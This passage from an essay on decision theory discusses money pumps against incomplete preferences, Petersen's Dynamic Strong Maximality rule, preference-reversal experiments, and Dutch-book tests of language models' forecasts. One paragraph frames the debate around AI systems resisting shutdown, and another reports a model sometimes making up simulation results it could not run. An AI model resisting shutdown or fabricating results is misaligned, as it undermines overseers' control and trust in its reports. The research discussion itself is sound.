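We assume that these small sums don't affect her lack of preference between the opera and the class. At the fourth offer, she may choose either option. If she refuses the third, she might therefore pay a euro for a class she could have had for nothing, and she can't get anything she prefers to the free class. So under the precaution she must take the class. At the second offer, she is then choosing between the opera for 2 euros and the class, and may choose either. If she refuses the first, she might pay 2 euros for the opera instead of 1, and she can't get anything she prefers to the opera for 1 euro. She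 must therefore pay the euro, although she could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing all four offers.

The argument assumes that what Nora may choose at any point depends only on what she can still get, not on what she turned down earlier. Gustafsson also used this premise against circular preferences. If Nora could take her earlier choices into account, she would not pay for the class at the fourth offer, because she had just refused it when it was free, and she would not need the precaution.

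Gustafsson considers someone who is certain that she will choose between unranked options by a tie-breaking rule that favours the harmless one. He replies that his argument for the precaution does not depend on what she expects to do. She could block the argument only by claiming that breaking her rule would be irrational, which contradicts the premise. He again treats the option she has turned down as a sunk cost.

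This is the weakest part of the argument. It requires Nora to pay a euro to avoid a decision that she is certain she will get right. The premise was more convincing when her preferences ran in a circle, because she could then keep to her plan only by refusing a room she preferred. Here she only has to choose between two options, neither of which she prefers to the other, and it seems reasonable to base that choice on what she has already done.

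Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that someone can choose rationally over time without a complete ranking. His puzzle is about someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari. He concludes that the relationship between preference and rational permission is subtler than philosophers usually assume. If he is right, the fact that Nora doesn't prefer the class to the opera for 1 euro may not be enough to show that she is permitted to choose either.

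### Theorems that presuppose a ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a *dominated strategy*, a course of action that leaves her worse off than another she could have taken. People often cite theorems in support of this claim.

The best-known candidate for a proof that incomplete preferences lead to losses is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's representation theorem. Under this theorem, someone counts as maximising expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. The theorem doesn't cover strategies or losses, so it can't show that violating an axiom leads to a loss. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same structure but also derives the person's probabilities from her preferences. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain credences,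 not preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closest, but it assumes that the person already has a complete ranking of the results. Roughly, under that assumption, a policy for responding to evidence is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

Money-pump arguments rely on premises about rationality that no theorem could establish, so Gustafsson's book doesn't refute Thornley. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to people who leave options unranked.

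Thornley is right about the theorems, but an argument can be good without being a theorem. His more important contribution is a rule for avoiding the loss, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, Nora would refuse to buy the opera ticket back for a euro after swapping it for the class.

The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided she knows which offers are coming, can predict her own choices, and has transitive preferences (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z). Suppose it did. She has turned down A and must choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she prefers A to B, but she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and kept A.

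Thornley later proposed a broader rule that also covers the mirror case. If Nora can see that the first swap will let her get the opera with a euro, she makes that swap.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a general rule and proves what the rule achieves. It builds on a rule for single choices from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). We first remove every option that the person likes less than some other available option. We then remove any option that she considers exactly as good as a removed one, and repeat this step until no more can be removed. The remaining options are *strongly maximal*.

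Suppose Nora prefers a front seat at the opera to a back seat, is indifferent between the back seat and a concert, and does not rank the front seat against the concert. If we removed only the back seat from her options, she could still choose the concert. Bradley's rule removes the concert too, because it is no better than the back seat, which she has rejected.

Some option always survives if and only if her preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that they contain no cycle in which she likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. This condition allows unranked options but rules out Nora's preferences among the hotel rooms.

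Petersen applies this to whole plans. Under *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, a plan is permitted at a given point if and only if:

1. It is strongly maximal among the plans that the person can still carry out.
2. No other plan that passes this first test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

When her friend charges a euro, Nora starts with three plans. She can keep the opera, swap once for the class, or swap twice and have the opera for 1 euro. She rules out the last plan because she prefers the first. If she swaps once, the class and the opera for 1 euro both pass the first test, since she prefers neither to the other. But of the two, only the class was permitted at the start, so the second test requires her to keep it.

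In the mirror case, she cannot keep the opera at the start because she prefers the opera with a euro to the opera alone. She must make the first swap, and may then keep the class or swap again.

| Nora's rule | Results allowed if her friend charges 1 euro | Results allowed if her friend pays 1 euro |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse any unranked swap | Opera, class, or opera for 1 euro | Opera, class, or opera with 1 euro |
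| Swap only for what she strictly prefers | Opera | Opera |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opera or class | Class, or opera with 1 euro |

The rule also protects her from Gustafsson's four offers. At the start, it permits only the plans that get her the opera or the class without payment. She refuses to pay at the first two offers, and then either takes the class at the third or keeps her ticket at the fourth.

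Petersen proves that when a person knows which offers are coming, a plan is permitted later if and only if it was permitted at the start. The person can therefore switch between permitted plans without ever carrying out one that was worse than another she could have chosen. The same holds if the offers depend on chance, as long as her preferences stay the same and the probability of each event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. If she uses the rule to reason backward from the last choice, she doesn't need the condition about probabilities. Bradley's original rule doesn't guarantee this, even with backward reasoning, because it lacks the second test.

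These theorems don't refute Gustafsson's premise, which the second test violates. He can still say that rationality doesn't require Nora to refuse the last swap. But she can follow a rule that never loses her a euro and never goes against her preferences, so we can't blame the loss on her lack of a ranking. Petersen's later paper in *Theory and Decision*, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, characterises the most permissive rule of this kind for people with incomplete but transitive preferences, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

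### The gain from filling in the ranking

The dispute arose partly from Thornley's proposal that AI systems might not resist shutdown if they did not rank futures with different shutdown times against each other. AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with unranked options can do better by committing to a more complete ranking.

In one example, two friends share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The first friend likes anchovy less than either, and the second likes it more than either, so as a pair they leave anchovy unranked against both. They therefore refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni. They would do better if they agreed in advance that the first friend will allow the swap to anchovy and the second will allow the swap to pepperoni. If necessary, they can let chance decide whether each promise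 takes effect, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both of them want.

The same thing could happen to Nora over a hundred Saturdays. On fifty of them she has an opera ticket and can swap it for a place in the class. On the other fifty she has a place in the class and can swap it for an opera ticket and a euro. If she refuses every unranked swap, she gets fifty operas and fifty classes. If she accepts every swap, she gets the same, plus 50 euros. She then acts as if she ranked the class above the opera, and the opera plus a euro above the class.

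This is a good argument against refusing every unranked swap, but Nora doesn't have to follow that rule. If she plans for all hundred Saturdays together, Dynamic Strong Maximality forbids her to refuse them all, because accepting them all is better. She can plan this way without coming to prefer the class to the opera.

Thornley grants that filling in the ranking can help someone who can't look ahead, if a more far-sighted person can fix their choices in advance. But it helps only if some opportunities are more common than others. Suppose that half the time, choosing the class leads to an offer of the opera with a euro, and the other half, choosing the opera leads to an offer of the class with a euro. If Nora chooses the opera with probability *p*, she misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. If the first case occurred 60 percent of the time,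 always choosing the class would reduce that probability to 0.4.

Wentworth objected that even a far-sighted agent may not know which offers will come, and that small examples with a few known offers are a poor model of the world. Petersen's theorems cover any finite number of offers and allow for chance, so a large number of offers is not a problem in itself. It is harder to say which gambles an agent with unranked options should prefer.

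Suppose there is an even chance that Nora's friend will offer her the opera with a euro after she has swapped her ticket for the class. If she swaps, she can get something better than the opera in one case and something unranked against it in the other. One of Thornley's critics concluded that she must swap. Thornley replied that the principle behind this conclusion leads to circular preferences. Consider two gambles on a coin:

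- The first gives the class at a cost of 1 euro on heads, and the opera with a euro on tails.
- The second gives the opera at a cost of 1 euro on heads, and the class with a euro on tails.

The critic's principle requires Nora to prefer the class to the first gamble, because the class is better on heads and unranked on tails. She must also prefer the first gamble to the opera, because the gamble is better on tails. For the same reasons, she must prefer the opera to the second gamble, and the second gamble to the class. These preferences are circular, so she would be open to money pumps. It therefore seems that she may keep her opera ticket when the better offer is uncertain, even if she later regrets it.

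Leaving options unranked also creates a difficulty that doesn't involve trades. *Negative dominance* says that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. *Independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory, says that someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that the two principles conflict for anyone who leaves options unranked across a rich enough range of outcomes. Petersen's rule can't remove this conflict, because the conflict is about what to prefer and the rule only covers how to choose over time.

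Thornley sees another way an agent might end up with a complete ranking. People who prefer X to Y usually have a reason to protect that preference, because if they came to prefer Y, they would make choices they now consider worse. But if Nora came to prefer the class to the opera, she would choose the class, which she doesn't now consider worse. She may therefore have no reason to stop the gap in her ranking from closing. Thornley calls this a serious limitation of his proposal. Others argue that closing one gap can lead to worse choices between other options, which would give her a reason to keep the gap.

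### Acting as if the ranking were complete

Wentworth also objects that Petersen's rule effectively completes the agent's preferences. Nora picks one of the permitted plans at the start, and from then on she acts just like someone who ranked its result first, whether or not she could have picked another plan.

Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. If we offered it the same choice again, it might go to the water.

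If we watch Nora carry out a single plan, we can always invent a complete ranking that explains what she does by putting the plan's result at the top. That ranking may fail to predict her other choices. Suppose she never takes the plain opera ticket when she could have one with a euro, but when choosing between the opera with a euro and the class, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. If we say she is indifferent between those two, and she values the extra euro, we would predict that she always chooses the class with a euro over the opera with a euro. If she still sometimes chooses the opera, no complete ranking explains all her choices.

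So when Nora foresees her offers, or at least their probabilities, the rule restricts her only as much as her initial choice of plan does. An offer she never considered can restrict her further. Suppose she gives up the opera for the class, thinking the choice is final, and her friend then unexpectedly offers her the ticket back for a euro. Under an extension of Petersen's rule, she may not take anything worse than an option she knew she could have had. Buying the ticket back is worse than having kept it, so in this one choice she must act as if she preferred the class to the opera for 1 euro, although she has no preference between them.

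Petersen proves that this can't happen if the unexpected choices lead only to results the agent already knew about. For cases where new results appear, he proves a limit on how far her choices can come to resemble a complete ranking. Suppose her options fall into separate classes, so that she can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. She can then always choose among the best options from each class, however many offers she receives. The proof assumes that no chance events occur.

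The limit applies to fewer people than it seems to, because unranked options rarely form such separate groups. An extra euro doesn't make Nora prefer the opera to the class, but an extra 500 euros surely would. She then ranks the opera plus 500 euros above both the opera alone and the class, though she can't rank those two against each other, so her options don't divide into the groups that the proof requires. She can still avoid paying for what she could have kept, but Petersen's limit doesn't show how much of her freedom to choose between the opera and the class would remain after a long series of surprises.

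## People and language models offered trades that lose for certain

Nora can follow a rule that keeps her from paying for what she could have kept, even if she never ranks the opera against the class. But we can't infer from a rule that would protect people what they do when somebody actually trades against them. They might become coherent, find a way round that particular trade, or go on losing. Besides evidence that someone is incoherent, we need separate evidence on whether anybody could profit from it and whether the loser would then change.

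Economists have mostly studied this with pairs of bets. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews their experiments and gives a typical pair:

- The *safe bet* has 35 chances in 36 of winning 4 dollars and 1 chance in 36 of losing 1 dollar.
- The *long shot* has 11 chances in 36 of winning 16 dollars and 25 chances in 36 of losing 1.50 dollars.

A safe bet and a long shot can each be worth about 3.85 dollars on average. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose the safe bet from such a pair but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called *preference reversal*. When the bets were for real, 32 percent of decisions fitted this pattern and 5 percent fitted the opposite one. The two psychologists repeated the experiment in Las Vegas, and *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals there too, even with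 bets that lose money on average.

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at 3 dollars and the long shot at 5. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 5 dollars, exchange it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 3. She then has no bet and is 2 dollars poorer.

### Two experiments with real losses

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien made these trades in an experiment published in 1985, which Braga describes. Participants chose between the bets in each of six pairs and priced every bet. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade their answers allowed, but not that they would be money-pumped. The experimenter then took each person through the cycle of trades once for every pair on which she had reversed her preference, and then repeated the whole procedure. Another group did the same tasks without the money pump.

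| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

When a person reverses, the price gap is the difference between her prices for the two bets. In the pump group, she lost that amount on each reversal. The losses shrank, but in the second run, people who had been through the pump still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

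Braga concludes that exploitation makes people less inconsistent. The data support this only weakly, because the pump group started with more reversals than the other group and ended with about as many. Some of its improvement may therefore have been regression to the mean. The price gap also shrank by 46 percent with the pump and 29 percent without it, so experience alone accounts for part of the reduction.

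In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reduced the experiment to little more than the pump. Their 83 participants considered three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. Anyone whose prices contradicted her choice lost real money in a round of trades, then answered again about the same pair until she was consistent. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed 1.7 rounds on average to stop. Braga's account gives enough detail to separate those who had already lost money on an earlier pair from those who had not:

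| Number who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already lost money | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| Had not yet lost money | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |
| Everyone | 29 of 83 | 16 of 83 | 7 of 83 |

By the third pair, reversals had almost disappeared. But on the second pair, people who had already lost money reversed nearly as often as those who hadn't (17 percent against 20 percent). This comparison may understate how much people learned from losing, since those who reversed on the first pair were presumably more prone to reversals.

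Braga's more basic objection is that Chu and Chu's participants never played the bets, so it didn't matter which they really preferred. To escape the pump, they only had to price the bet they had chosen at least as high as the other. The experiment shows that people quickly learn to give answers nobody can exploit, but not that their preferences have become coherent.

### Coherence or a lower price for long shots

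Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices and to lotteries over experiences of nature, which suggests that people had learned more than how to answer Chu and Chu's questions. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that one of these experiences was seeing a grizzly bear. They also describe a later study by Cherry and Shogren, in which people improved after only hearing about imaginary money pumps.

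In these studies, people became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. In the later study, they also lowered their prices for long shots unrelated to the pairs. Their learning therefore extended beyond the pairs, but they may have learned to pay less for long shots rather than to make their choices and prices agree.

That could still be the right correction. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the source of the reversals by offering people a sum of money between their two prices. Someone who prices the safe bet at 3 dollars and the long shot at 5, for example, would get to choose between 4 dollars and each bet. If she takes the 4 dollars over the long shot, she contradicts her price of 5. If she takes the long shot over the 4 dollars, the 4 dollars over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot, her choices run in a circle. Braga reports that, of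 the 620 reversals the three could test this way, 66 percent came from overpricing the long shot alone and only 10 percent from circular choices. Lower prices for long shots would therefore remove most reversals, but they would not help Nora with her three hotel rooms, because her circular choices involve no prices.

Someone may also understand the loss and still find no honest way to avoid it. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which Lichtenstein led a student through a losing series of trades. The student had priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, but always chose the safe bet. He agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot, exchange it for the safe bet, and sell that for 401. He saw at once that he had lost 149 points, and said he might change something. But to become consistent, he would have had to price the long shot below 400, which he thought was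 less than it was worth, or choose it over the safe bet, which he didn't want to do. He had not settled on any change by the end of the interview, though the points were imaginary, so he had little reason to try harder.

### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues point out that transparent money pumps are rare in ordinary life outside confidence tricks. They suggest that people protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by having consistent preferences. Contributors to an online discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, struggled to find clear cases. One proposed that when people notice a circle in their preferences, they fix it but are left with another. This is speculation, but it fits the experimental results on long shots.

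Ordinary trading might make people coherent without a money pump. In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had people offer bets for sale in the same auction five times, with immediate results. By Braga's figures, among people who chose the safe bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75 to 28 percent. But among those who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safe bet higher rose from 8 to 33 percent. Overall, contradictions between choices and prices fell from about 48 to 30 percent of cases. The remaining contradictions no longer went mostly in one direction, so they may have been random mistakes.

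These people may not have discovered what the bets were worth to them. Their asking prices tended to follow the previous market price, which carried no information about their own tastes. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to control for this, and found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience but preference reversal did not.

Paying people for truthful answers may also make them more consistent, whether or not anybody exploits them. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined earlier experiments and found that such payments brought people's choices and prices closer together, enough that stable preferences plus some error explained the results.

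### Odds from language models

In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reported Dutch-book tests of three language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They asked each model for the probabilities of future events in 30 scenarios, ten for each of these rules:

1. The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.
2. A narrower event is never more probable than a wider one that contains it.
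3. Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

When each question was in a separate chat, almost every pairing of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When related questions were in one chat, with the earlier answers still visible, violations were much rarer. Gemini's rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios.

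In separate chats, Gemini gave a probability of 60 percent that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80 percent that it would control at least 75 percent. But if Russia controls at least 75 percent, it also controls at least 70 percent. If the model traded at these prices, a bookmaker could sell it a ticket for 80 cents that pays one dollar if Russia controls at least 75 percent, and buy a ticket from it for 60 cents that pays one dollar if Russia controls at least 70 percent.

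| Share of the Donbass under Russian control | Prices paid and received | Ticket on "at least 75%" | Ticket on "at least 70%" | Model's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | −0.20 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| 70% to just under 75% | −0.20 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
| Under 70% | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The overall rates are harder to interpret than this example. Filbry and colleagues counted every gap, however small, and allowed some randomness in the models' answers, so even the same question might have received different answers in two chats. They also paired some questions that differ slightly in meaning. For example, they treat courts "blocking" restrictions on postal voting as the same event as courts "striking down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's 70 percent for blocking and 60 percent for striking down may therefore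 be coherent.

A bookmaker can exploit two of a language model's chats together even if neither contains a contradiction, as with Christensen's husband and wife who share a bank account. Filbry and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a lasting, shared store of beliefs rather than to an inability to apply simple rules of probability.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) argued that language models are bound to make bad bets because a model divides its probability among all the texts that could come next. If any other text is possible, the probabilities of "It will rain" and "It will not rain" add up to less than 1. But these are the probabilities that those words will appear, while a bookmaker needs the price the model would put on rain. When Filbry and colleagues asked for such numbers in a single chat, Gemini and Gemma mostly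 gave coherent ones.

### What a trader's profit measures

Filbry and colleagues didn't measure the size of the violations, because a bookmaker can increase any sure profit by raising the stakes. But if every ticket pays one dollar, the profit can serve as a score. Gemini gave probabilities of 50 and 55 percent for a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and for its negation, so a trader who sold it both tickets at those prices would make 5 cents. For a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and its negation, the probabilities were 35 and 88 percent, and the trader would make 23 cents. Each case counts as one violation, although the second profit is over four times as large.

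The score depends on how we set the stakes. Gemini gave probabilities of 3 and 10 percent for two descriptions of a conflict between India and Pakistan with at least 1,000 deaths. The trader would make 7 cents per pair of tickets, the same as if the answers had been 50 and 57 percent. But per dollar spent on the cheaper ticket, he would make $2.33 in the first case and 14 cents in the second.

A forecaster can have a low score without being accurate. A model that gave 50 percent to every event and to its negation would offer no certain profit on these pairs, but its forecasts would be uninformative. Removing a contradiction improves accuracy slightly. Subtracting 11.5 points from each of the Taiwan probabilities makes them 23.5 and 76.5 percent, which add up to 100. The sum of their squared distances from the truth then falls by about 0.03 whether or not the event happens, as expected from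 de Finetti's theorem about distance. But that sum is still about 1.17 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't, so accuracy depends far more on whether the forecast leaned the right way.

Correcting one contradiction can also create another. Suppose we set both of Gemini's Donbass probabilities to 70 percent, and the model had also given 20 percent to Russia controlling less than 75 percent. That 20 percent and the old 80 percent added up to 100, but with the new 70 percent the total is only 90. A trader could then buy a ticket on each outcome for 90 cents in all and make 10 cents whichever happens. To avoid this, we must adjust all the related probabilities together.

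### Changing beliefs on evidence

The Dutch-book tests used forecasts made without new evidence. Filbry and colleagues separately tested how models update on evidence, by comparing them with Bayes' rule instead of looking for bets. In a game of twenty questions, they asked models how well each animal fitted all the answers so far, and how likely each single answer was for that animal. Bayes' rule turns the second set of numbers into a probability for each animal, so a model's two sets of numbers could conflict even if it knew a great deal about animals.

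Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models departed widely from the rule after a few questions. By the end, an ideal reasoner that chose its own questions gave the right animal a probability over 30 percentage points higher than any of these models. Three of the models could also reason before answering, which made them more consistent and narrowed their gap with the ideal reasoner. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Consistency and success went together here, but reasoning may have improved each independently.

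In another task, the models received all the probabilities they needed to identify invented proteins. After one measurement, the correct probability for one protein was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. Anyone who planned to adopt 0.643 after that measurement would be open to Lewis's Dutch strategy. In a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a computer simulation, but when it couldn't run one, it sometimes made up the results. When it had a programming tool, it ran the simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

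Filbry and colleagues made no trades and showed the models no losses, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would change after being exploited. The models became more consistent when they could see their earlier answers, reason at length or run a program. The three researchers recommend that AI systems that do scientific research keep an explicit record of their current beliefs from one conversation to the next. A model asked about 75 percent of the Donbass could then check its earlier answer about 70 percent.
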